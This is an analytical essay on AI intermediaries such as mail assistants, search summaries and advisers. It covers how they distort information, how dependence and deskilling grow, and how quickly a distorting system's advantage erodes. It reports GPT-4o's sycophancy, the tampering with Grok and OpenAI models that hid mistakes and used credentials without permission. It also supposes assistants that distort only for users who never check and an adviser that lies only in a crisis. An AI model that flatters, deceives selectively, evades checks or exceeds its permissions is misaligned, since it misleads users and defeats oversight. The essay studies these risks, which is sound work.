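For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and broke the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% didn't appear in the text that the researchers could retrieve. If they analysed every summary that appeared, each contained about 13 claims on average, or roughly one contradicted claim for every two summaries. A contradicted claim isn't always false, since the cited page could be wrong, and many of the mistakes were presumably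 trivial. Still, contradictions seem far more common than visits in which Pew's participants opened a source.

Better sources alone wouldn't solve this. Xu and colleagues found little connection between the credibility of the cited pages and how faithfully the summaries reported them. A reader who recognises a respected hospital among the links might trust the summary without opening the page, although the summary could have changed what the hospital wrote.

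The links can also be missing when readers most need them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's AI summaries for 3,481 medical questions, and 327 of the summaries cited no source. Summaries were more likely to lack sources when the question was long, complex or risky.

A slant is harder to notice than a false statement, because every sentence in a slanted summary can be true. Xu and colleagues' audit wouldn't detect the slant in a summary that accurately reported three arguments for a policy and left out the three against it. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI summaries on imitation search pages changed people's attitudes and their support for policies. People can therefore form opinions from a few sentences above the search results, even if they only wanted to look something up.

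Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that people notice little of what an intermediary leaves out. Participants generally didn't realise that the browser extension was removing entire summaries, and they were as satisfied with their searches as everyone else. The removal was harder to notice because the extension moved the other results up to fill the gap, and Google doesn't show a summary for every search. But a sentence missing from a summary of forty emails leaves no gap either, and the manager has no other version to compare it with.

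A few people who check a public summary can protect the rest, as with the fishermen's phones, because one of them may complain loudly enough for Google to correct a mistake. The manager lacks this protection because nobody else reads the summaries she gets. The assistant's operator can also record whether she ever opens the original threads. If she never does, a system that distorted on purpose could use its logs to target her, while giving accurate summaries to colleagues who check.

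## Could people and organisations still manage without an AI intermediary?

If the manager discovers that her mail assistant left out an important objection and decides to stop relying on it, she will need the original threads and colleagues she can ask. To do without other AI intermediaries, she might also need a skill, such as speaking Turkish, or another company's permission to use a different service. Someone who has relied on an AI system for years could have lost any of these without noticing.

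### Someone else to ask

The best field evidence so far suggests that an AI assistant can strengthen its users' ties with colleagues, although one that answers most questions could leave them with fewer people to turn to, because people get to know their colleagues partly by asking them for help. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, a working paper by Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. One group got an AI assistant that could draw on the firm's own knowledge, while the other worked as usual. After three months, the employees with the assistant had become more central in both the collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks.

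HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* reports that employees with the assistant gained about 7.8 collaboration ties on average, compared with 1.1 for the others. In the knowledge network, they gained 5.2 ties, compared with 0.8. They approached more colleagues and were also approached by more.

An assistant could have this effect by translating between technical experts and everyone else, so that a salesperson can ask a technician a better question. It might also make people more worth consulting, because they can quickly find out what happened with an old customer. Another version of the paper's abstract, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, suggests that it also frees up time for working with others. Technical support staff gained more as sources of knowledge than sales staff did. If sales staff used to carry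 questions to the technicians, some colleagues may now be asking the technicians directly.

The extra ties would help if the assistant failed, but some of them might depend on it. A salesperson and a technician who understand each other only with its help could lose touch without it. The firm's employees still had the assistant when the researchers measured their networks, so we don't know how many of the new ties would last if it were removed.

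Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine working on a presentation due the same day, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. Their ratings were 0.24 points lower on average when they had imagined using AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points). For looking up information, the drop was 0.12 points, which could be due to chance.

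Whether colleagues could see the AI conversation made more difference. Ratings were about 0.31 points lower when participants imagined using AI privately than when they imagined using it in a shared workspace. Since about half of the AI scenarios were of each kind, we estimate that private use lowered ratings by roughly 0.39 points compared with using no AI, and shared use by roughly 0.09. Participants said that in a shared workspace they wouldn't have to explain the problem from scratch, and colleagues could see that they had already tried to solve it.

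Both results could be true of the same person. Suppose a salesperson used to ask five colleagues for help four times a month each, and now asks ten colleagues once a month each. She has twice as many ties but asks for help half as often. The scenarios also stopped after one task, whereas the employees in the field experiment took on more projects, which presumably brought them into contact with more people. Some of their new ties came from colleagues who approached them, and Chow and colleagues didn't ask about being approached.

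The kind of assistant is a less convincing explanation. An assistant that knows the firm, unlike a general chatbot, could tell an engineer which colleague has solved a similar problem. But Chow and colleagues described both kinds to their participants, and the ratings differed by only 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. Reading about an assistant may not have the same effect as using one for three months, though. How the firm introduced its assistant may have mattered too, since HCL Review reports that the firm's leaders endorsed it and trained people to use it.

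The field experiment is better evidence of whether people would still know whom to call, though the scenarios may be better evidence of whether they would think to call during an ordinary task. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) falls between the two, finding no significant link between AI adoption in software teams and how often people coordinated with each other. De Stefano and Oseguera's registered trial, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (2026), should help because it will log how often 220 freelancers working in pairs consult each other and a supervisor, with and without AI. It runs until February 2027.

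People may also be reluctant to use the contacts they have. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, gave up AI chatbots for four working days. They expected other people to find their questions tiresome. One feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for somebody who asks others what he could easily search for himself. Some who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot had been. Others put tasks off until the study was over. Ten people are too few to establish how common each reaction is, but their experiences show how somebody with plenty of colleagues could still feel stuck.

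### When the managers have gone

A company can also remove the people its employees would have asked. Middle managers spend much of their time passing news up and instructions down. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (2026), the investor Roelof Botha and Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, propose giving this work to AI.

Lin (2026), in *AI Organizations Without Managers*, gives a sympathetic account of the idea. Employees already leave a trail of messages, documents and code. An AI system would turn this into a constantly updated picture of the company, which people could consult instead of going through a chain of managers. Nobody's main job would be to carry information. Some employees would make things, others would answer for particular results, and former senior leaders would coach people on the job.

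Block has already done part of this. By Lin's account, it cut its workforce by nearly 40%, abolished titles such as vice president and manager, and reduced its layers of management to two or three, and it eventually aims to have none. But Lin gives no measurements of how accurate the AI system's picture is or whether decisions have improved.

Dorsey's case rests partly on the claim that managers are bad at this work. They shade their reports to protect themselves, and a report that passes through several of them can end up far from the truth. An AI system has no career to protect, and this kind of isolation can make a broker safer to use. But the system reads what employees write, and they still have careers to protect. An engineer who would have hidden a delay from his manager can also leave it out of his messages, especially if he knows the system reads them, and the system may miss the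 worried look that a good manager might have noticed.

Going back could also be hard. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers and three layers of managers, with ten people reporting to each manager. It needs 111 managers. With two layers it needs only 33, but each manager has about 32 people to keep track of. If the AI system failed, or the firm stopped trusting it, a manager who spent half an hour a week with each person would need 16 hours instead of five. The firm could hire more managers, but they would need time to learn who knew what.

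Lin describes an online retailer that removed its managers before this kind of AI existed. About 18% of employees left, and the company eventually moderated the new system. Lin thinks the experiment struggled because nothing took over the managers' work of gathering information, so employees had to do it in one meeting after another. If that's right, a firm that replaced its managers with AI and then lost the AI would have the same problem. The AI would also be built into the organisation, which tends to keep a broker in place.

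### Can people still do the work?

When there is nobody to ask, people have to do the work themselves. Some of the most direct evidence on whether professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. Researchers can measure how well doctors do when the software is off, though it isn't a broker between people.

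The best-known result is from a 2025 study in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. It covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before and 22.4% of those after.

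Doctors dispute whether this was a loss of skill, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas they found per examination didn't fall significantly.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly by taking the software away. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, but afterwards they did no better or worse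 than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients.

This makes a large loss of skill less likely, though the experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a fall to about 23%. The software hadn't improved their detection rate, so they may never have come to rely on it. In a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), one centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms didn't decline, perhaps because doctors who worked in both kinds of room kept practising without help.

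The evidence of harm is stronger for people still learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. Chatbot users who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Because people chose how to use the chatbot, this last comparison may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. Participants in the experiment were also paid the same whatever they answered, so they had little reason to try hard.

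Programmers show a similar pattern. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which people who used AI for unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later test of skill. In another experiment, reported in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices built a program with AI and then had to repair it without AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had to explain the code the AI wrote as they worked. According to the paper, having to explain the code made learners work out why it worked.

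An organisation can therefore lose a skill even if none of its experts forget anything. Today's experienced negotiators learned to negotiate without AI. If their firm lets AI handle the routine deals that beginners used to practise on, it may have nobody to take over when those negotiators retire. The firm would then face the same delay that Venice did with its interpreters.

Outages give some idea of what happens when AI disappears without warning. *AIDA* (2026) studied traders on the Ethereum blockchain who write programs that profit from small price differences. While OpenAI's services were down, traders released about a third fewer new programs than usual. Programs already running traded as normal, and releases picked up again on the third day. Some traders seem to have waited for the service to come back, but most releases went ahead. Waiting makes sense when an outage lasts for hours,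 so we can infer little from this about what people would do if they expected to be without AI for a year.

*AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of a slightly longer interruption, Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Less experienced developers produced more code, and better code, after the ban began than before, though some of them may have evaded it or never used ChatGPT. AI systems were also much worse at programming in 2023, so losing one today would probably hurt a developer's work more.

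### Permission to use another route

Clients who leave a freelance marketplace to avoid its fees need only the freelancer's agreement, but someone switching from one shopping agent to another may need the shop's agreement.

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over this in November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon argued that the agent entered its site without permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that customers may choose who shops for them. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge accepted that the agent had the customer's permission, but thought it probably needed Amazon's too. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

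Whoever wins the case, customers can still shop on Amazon by hand, but the outcome affects which AI systems can act for them there. If a shop may exclude outside agents, a shopper who suspects the shop's own assistant of favouring certain sellers can't send an independent agent to log in and compare. She loses a way to check the assistant as well as a way to replace it. Amazon does have legitimate reasons for wanting control, since it may have to deal with the complaint if an agent orders the wrong thing or exposes somebody's payment details.

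Contracts can also delay a replacement. Suppose a firm has 20 months left on its contract for a mail assistant and must pay £2,000 a month whether or not it uses the assistant. A rival charges the same, plus £30,000 to install. Switching now would cost an extra £70,000 over the 20 months, so it is worthwhile only if the old assistant's distortions cost the firm more than £3,500 a month. If the contract had just ended, the only extra cost would be installation, and the threshold over the same period would be £1,500 a month. A firm losing £2,000 a month to the assistant's distortions would therefore keep it until the contract came up for renewal.

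If the firm changes assistants, it can usually copy its emails and documents to the new service. It may be unable to copy what the old assistant has learned from them, such as which customers the manager worries about or how she likes her summaries. European data protection law gives people a right to move personal data they have provided to a company, known as data portability, but this probably doesn't cover what the company has inferred from that data. The new assistant would have to learn these things again, and might seem worse than the old one for the first few weeks even if it was more honest.

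### Replacing a system that is already built in

Estimates of how long a replacement takes range from days to years. The longest comes from a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, have adopted Chinese AI models that anyone can download. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

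Engineers have used AI to replace other kinds of software very quickly. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a programming tool with about 535,000 lines of code, to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

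The chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work, and their prediction supports that policy. The rewrites actually happened, but replacing an AI model is a different kind of job. Sumner could check whether the new version of Bun did the same thing as the old one. A firm that replaces an AI model doesn't want exactly the same behaviour, particularly if it is leaving because the old model distorted things. It has to decide what a good summary looks like and then check that the new model produces one.

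Rewriting code is also only part of the work of replacing a model. Suppose a replacement would once have taken 24 months: 12 to rewrite software and 12 to find every place the firm uses the old model, test the new one, get approval and retrain staff. If AI cuts the rewriting to two months, the replacement still takes 14. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a test in which AI systems still had difficulty setting up and connecting business software with many components. It also notes that two leading studies of AI coding tools didn't directly measure whether customers cancel a subscription after building their own replacement, which would be better evidence than the speed of a rewrite.

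A simple tool could be much quicker to replace. If a firm uses a model only to summarise mail, and its software lets it choose between several models, it might switch in an afternoon and spend a few weeks checking the results. A firm that has built the same model into its hiring, customer service and accounts could well need years. If it had downloaded the model, it would at least have some control over the timing, because the developer can't switch off a copy that runs on the firm's own computers.

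The fast rewrites also depended on AI, which suggests that a firm could leave one AI company fairly quickly by using another company's model to do the work. Going back to people would take longer if the firm had to train them first.

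## How fast would an AI intermediary's advantage erode?

A firm won't start replacing its mail assistant until somebody suspects a problem with it. Suppose an engineer mentions in the corridor that he objected to a contract, and the manager realises that she never saw his objection in a summary. She has to confirm that the assistant left it out and find out whether it does this often. Then she has to find another way to get the same information, and enough of her colleagues have to start using it. The assistant keeps at least part of its advantage throughout this process.

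The stages don't always come in this order. A firm that already pays for two assistants has an alternative before anybody suspects the first one. People may also leave for a cheaper service without suspecting anything, and the advantage then starts to shrink straight away.

### A delay followed by a decline

In a simple model, the advantage stays whole for a delay *D*, which covers suspicion, confirmation and the search for an alternative. Users then leave at a constant hazard rate *h*. At any later time *t*, the share of the advantage that remains is

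e^(−*h*(*t* − *D*))

Half of it is gone at time *D* + (ln 2)/*h*.

Suppose *D* is three months. If 90% of the remaining advantage then disappears each year, half is gone after about 6.6 months. If only 10% disappears each year, this takes nearly seven years. The 90% comes from Burt's bankers, whose ties could probably lapse more easily than a software subscription. The 10% is a much slower rate for comparison. These figures illustrate how much the answer depends on how fast people leave, and they aren't forecasts.

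| Delay before users start to leave | Half gone, at 90% a year | Half gone, at 50% a year | Half gone, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.8 months | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 6.8 years |
| 2 years | 2.3 years | 3 years | 8.6 years |

Discovering a distortion sooner makes a large difference if people leave quickly once they know. If they leave at 10% a year, the intermediary keeps at least half its advantage for more than six years, even when the delay is cut from two years to a week.

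An average rate can also hide a group of users who rarely leave. Suppose half of a service's users leave at 90% a year and the other half at 10%. After one year, half of all users remain, the same as if everyone left at 50% a year. After five years, 30% remain, compared with 3% at the uniform 50% rate. A split like this is plausible, because in Yazan and colleagues' experiment some people looked up every answer and others looked up none.

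The model doesn't include what people can do without leaving. A manager who has caught one omission may keep the assistant but start reading the important threads herself. The assistant then has less influence over her, even though the firm is still a customer.

### How long recent distortions lasted

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The distortion lasted about five days. OpenAI's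 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even five days could have affected a lot of decisions.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the testers. It had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and it thinks these probably made the answers more agreeable. If so, users' approval helped cause the sycophancy and then made it harder to notice.

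People noticed a distortion in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, within hours. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball or video games. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's later explanation that somebody had changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Users had noticed by the afternoon, according to NBC DFW (2025), and CNBC got similar replies using several accounts. By the next morning the replies had changed. Platformer reports that someone deleted many of the old ones. That evening xAI blamed an unauthorised modification.

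Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with ‘white genocide'?* (2025) describes a test by Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. She sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about South African farmers. Golbeck concluded that somebody had written the response into the system but made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. If she was right, a more careful change might have lasted much longer. If Grok had slanted its answers only when people asked about South Africa, few of them would have found it odd that the subject came up.

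When some users asked Grok to explain itself on Wednesday, its answer was that it seemed to have received an instruction to address the topic. By Thursday, the answer was that nobody had programmed it to promote harmful ideologies. The first answer fits xAI's explanation, but users couldn't have known at the time whether to believe it, because chatbots often make things up.

Exposure didn't stop similar incidents. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). In July the company temporarily took Grok offline after the chatbot praised Hitler, PolitiFact reports. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's standing instructions, which should make some future changes easier to confirm, but the instructions don't show outsiders what a model has learned in training.

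A covert experiment on Reddit lasted much longer. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary by the University of Zurich researchers who ran the experiment, covers four months from November 2024. AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. For some comments, another model first guessed the person's age, politics and other traits from their earlier posts. Of these comments, 18% persuaded the person to acknowledge a change of mind, compared with 3% of comments by ordinary users. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* counts more than 1,700 AI comments, some from accounts that claimed to be a rape victim or a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

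These accounts show how long hidden AI influence can go unnoticed, though they weren't strictly intermediaries, since they posed as ordinary forum members and didn't carry messages between people. The researchers report that no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments. Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms but said it didn't know about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

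The forum learned of the experiment because the researchers told its moderators in March 2025. The moderators told everyone else about a month later, after giving the university time to answer their complaint. The four months therefore measure how long the researchers chose to continue the experiment. If they had not disclosed it, the forum might not have found out for years.

Some users may have kept suspicions to themselves. The moderators had to reassure users, in an announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that the forum's Rule 3 didn't stop them from discussing these fake accounts. A rule that discourages people from accusing each other of being bots may keep a discussion civil, but it also makes it harder for people to learn that others share their suspicion.

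The clearest case from 2026 is America.gov, a US government chatbot that President Donald Trump launched on 29 September. Its answers were supposed to come from official sources. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that it initially contradicted Trump's claim that fraud had decided the 2020 election. The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, and the chatbot started replying that it couldn't answer political questions, including whether he had ever been impeached.

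Reporters had the chatbot's earlier answers on record, so everyone could see that something had changed, but the reason was harder to confirm. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) found the chatbot still refusing the election question a day later, and it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House's statement didn't address this. Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users got answers while others got refusals, so one person's screenshot couldn't show what everyone else was getting. The chatbot also continued to contradict Trump's claim about record inflation. Users can at least see from a refusal that they need to look elsewhere, which they couldn't see from an answer that quietly left out the audits and recounts.

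Other distortions have no known starting date. In August 2026, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported overtly racist answers in Google's AI Overviews. A month earlier, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) described a study that found major AI models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Someone who got one such refusal would have had little reason to suspect a pattern across several companies' models.

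Any list like this one omits distortions that nobody has detected. Suppose 20 distortions begin in the same year, and people discover the ten obvious ones within a week but need ten years to discover the others. A list compiled after two years would contain only the obvious ones, so discovery would always appear to take less than a week.

Companies could fill part of this gap by reporting what they find in their own models. OpenAI introduced a formal process for this in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). Such reports may include behaviour that outsiders would never have found, but the company decides which behaviour is concerning enough to investigate.

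We can also learn much more from these incidents about the delay than about how fast people leave afterwards. OpenAI restored its older model within days, and Grok's replies returned to normal, before most users had much reason to look for another chatbot. An operator that repairs each distortion quickly may keep its position through many of them.

### A public search summary and a private assistant

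A blatant distortion in a search summary should not last long if the summary has several rivals. Millions of people may see it, and anyone can repeat the search, save the result and compare it with another search engine's answer. Readers can also find an alternative immediately, because the ordinary results are further down the same page.

A slight slant could last for years. Xu and colleagues found that mistakes are common in these summaries, so readers who notice one have little reason to suspect a pattern. To detect it, researchers would have to collect thousands of summaries and check whether the mistakes favoured one side. If the answers varied from person to person, as they did on America.gov, the researchers would also need many different accounts.

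Readers may stay even after they learn of a distortion. Each decides alone, and someone who stops trusting the summaries about medicines may still use them for cinema times. Suppose reporters expose a distortion within a week and the operator fixes it the next day, but 10% of the remaining readers leave each year. The distortion lasts at most eight days, and the service still has more than half of its readers after six years. Rivals may therefore limit how badly a search summary can distort things without doing much to end its position.

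A firm's only knowledge assistant is harder for outsiders to test because reporters can't question it. An employee who gets a misleading answer may be the only person who ever sees it. The answer will raise suspicion only if someone inside the firm, such as the engineer whose objection disappeared, knows enough to find it strange.

Employees could confirm a suspicion quickly if they worked together. One manager checking two threads a day would need nearly two years to get through the 900 or so it takes to tell a slanted assistant from a careless one. At the same rate, 100 employees would finish in four and a half days. This works only if the assistant treats them all alike and somebody organises the checks. A manager who worries about looking foolish may never ask her colleagues to take part.

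When a firm switches assistants, all its employees move at once, so the model's gradual decline fits this case badly. Suppose nobody suspects the assistant for six months, the firm takes another month to confirm the problem, and it then waits a year for its contract to end while it tests a replacement. If employees rely on the assistant as before until then, it keeps its whole advantage for 19 months and loses it in a day.

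This could be worth more to an intermediary than a slow decline. In a slow decline, the advantage remaining at each moment adds up to *D* + 1/*h*. With a three-month delay and a 90% annual loss after that, the total equals about 8.2 months of full advantage, less than half of the firm's 19 months. A few loyal users may remain for years in a slow decline, but full reliance on the assistant lasted longer at the firm.

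They could reduce that total without waiting for the contract to end. Anyone who knows about the distortion can read the original documents or call a colleague. If they do, the assistant loses much of its influence over important decisions after seven months, even if people still use it to look up the holiday policy.

### Does dependence slow the erosion?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, and that people can control it with fairly ordinary methods such as audits and monitoring. If they are right, an AI intermediary's advantage may erode quickly, because rivals will have time to appear while people still talk to each other directly and courts, regulators and newspapers still have their own sources. But organisations may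 be just as slow to remove an AI system as they were to adopt it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry more about what happens while people rely on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI takes over more of that work, people could gradually lose influence without any AI system planning it. An intermediary might similarly become harder to remove because each year the firm has fewer employees who remember how to share information without it, and those who do have less say.

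In the model, if people leave an intermediary at a constant rate of 0.3 per year, half its advantage is gone after 2.3 years. If growing dependence instead halves that rate every year, the rate falls to 0.15 after one year and 0.075 after two. The rate over all future years then adds up to only 0.3/ln 2, or about 0.43, so the intermediary always keeps at least e^(−0.43), or about 65%, of its advantage.

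A rival that became easier to use each year would have the opposite effect, so the disagreement is largely about whether dependence grows faster than the alternatives improve. The evidence on workplace ties and skills is mixed, but the signs of harm are clearer among people who are still learning.

Dependence could also lengthen the delay. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people with good information can recognise which tools improve their reasoning, so they tend to get better ones, while people with bad information find it harder to improve anything. It compares this with cults, which often make members cut contact with friends and relatives who question the group. A mail assistant could have a milder version of this effect without anyone intending it. If the manager stops chatting to engineers in the corridor because she has already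 read the assistant's summary, she won't hear the remark that would have made her suspicious.

Forethought also expects some early AI tools to be hard to replace. People can't easily judge whether a tool gives a fair picture of a complicated subject, so they may prefer a flawed one they already trust to a better one they don't know.

In the past, people often responded to distortion by losing trust and creating new ways to find out what was true. Anyone spreading falsehoods also needed willing helpers, some of whom refused. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both limits by doing the helpers' work and by changing what people read faster than they can adapt. But AI could also make checking much easier, for example by tracing a claim back to where it first appeared. Forethought suggests that such tools could favour honest people because a claim's origin is hard to fake.

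Forethought's article relies on reasoning and historical comparisons, and concludes that the advantage could erode quickly or slowly. The incidents give more support to fast erosion, at least for distortions that seem odd to someone. CNBC's reporters, Golbeck and the Associated Press could all test a chatbot without depending on it. The average user can therefore become quite dependent without distortions taking much longer to detect, as long as some capable people stay independent and can see the same answers. Such people can't see a private assistant's answers, so deepening dependence seems a more serious worry for firms.

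### When one use is enough

Suppose a government has 48 hours to decide whether a neighbour's troops are preparing to invade or only holding an exercise. Its ministers rely on an AI adviser to condense the thousands of reports coming in. If the adviser leaves out the reports that point to an exercise, the ministers may order an attack they can't take back.

This decision depends on whether somebody exposes the adviser's omission within two days, so it would make no difference whether the adviser's advantage had a half-life of six months or seven years. Grok's users took perhaps half a day to notice its strange replies, but those replies were public and unrelated to the questions. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, even with hundreds of millions of users, whereas a secret adviser might have only a dozen users, all short of sleep.

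If exposure is equally likely at any moment and takes *m* days on average, the chance that it comes within *t* days is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

If the omission takes an average of three days to come to light, ministers have a 49% chance of learning about it before the two-day deadline. The chance would rise to 63% if they could wait one more day. If it takes an average of three months, the chance is only about 2% after two days and 3% after three. Waiting therefore helps only when exposure is likely to be fast, and in a real crisis another day could let the neighbour's troops cross the border.

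The government would do better to set up an alternative before the crisis begins. A small team could read a sample of the original reports and write its own assessment before seeing the AI adviser's. Somebody could also keep a direct line to the neighbour's general staff. Ministers would then compare the accounts routinely, without having to suspect the adviser first.

An adviser that deliberately distorted information could pass every routine check for years and lie only in this crisis. Ministers might stop trusting it the following week, but it would already have achieved its aim.

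Other uses of an information advantage need much longer. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short note that deliberately argues only one side, points out that controlling information has played a significant role in both coups and the gradual weakening of democracies. It cites the argument that coups are coordination games, in which each participant's best choice depends on what others will do. If officers want to be on the winning side, a false report that most of the army has already joined could persuade enough of them to join that it becomes true. The people behind the report might need to control information for only a night.

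Weakening a democracy usually takes years, which gives people more chances to resist. The note argues that legislatures and courts respond to public opinion, so they are more likely to stand up to a government when people can see that it is seizing power. An AI intermediary that helped such a government would have to keep misleading people through several elections and court cases, which gives rivals and reporters time to expose it. But the note accepts that a government could become so powerful that people could not reverse what it had done, even once they understood it.

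Resistance can work without everyone being well informed. The note suggests that better tools for journalists, lawyers and economists could make a difference even if few other people used them. These tools would help most against a slow seizure of power, because newspapers need time to investigate and courts need time to hear cases.

Faster erosion could even lead an intermediary to tell a harmful lie sooner. While Ruth expected £50,000 in future rent, Ada could deter her from telling a lie worth £2,000 by checking 5% of her claims, because Ruth would lose £2,500 on average for each lie. If Sam is about to start dealing with Ada and Ben, and Ruth expects only another £20,000 before the rent disappears, her average loss falls to £1,000 and the lie becomes worthwhile. To deter it as strongly as before, Ada would have to check 12.5% of Ruth's claims.
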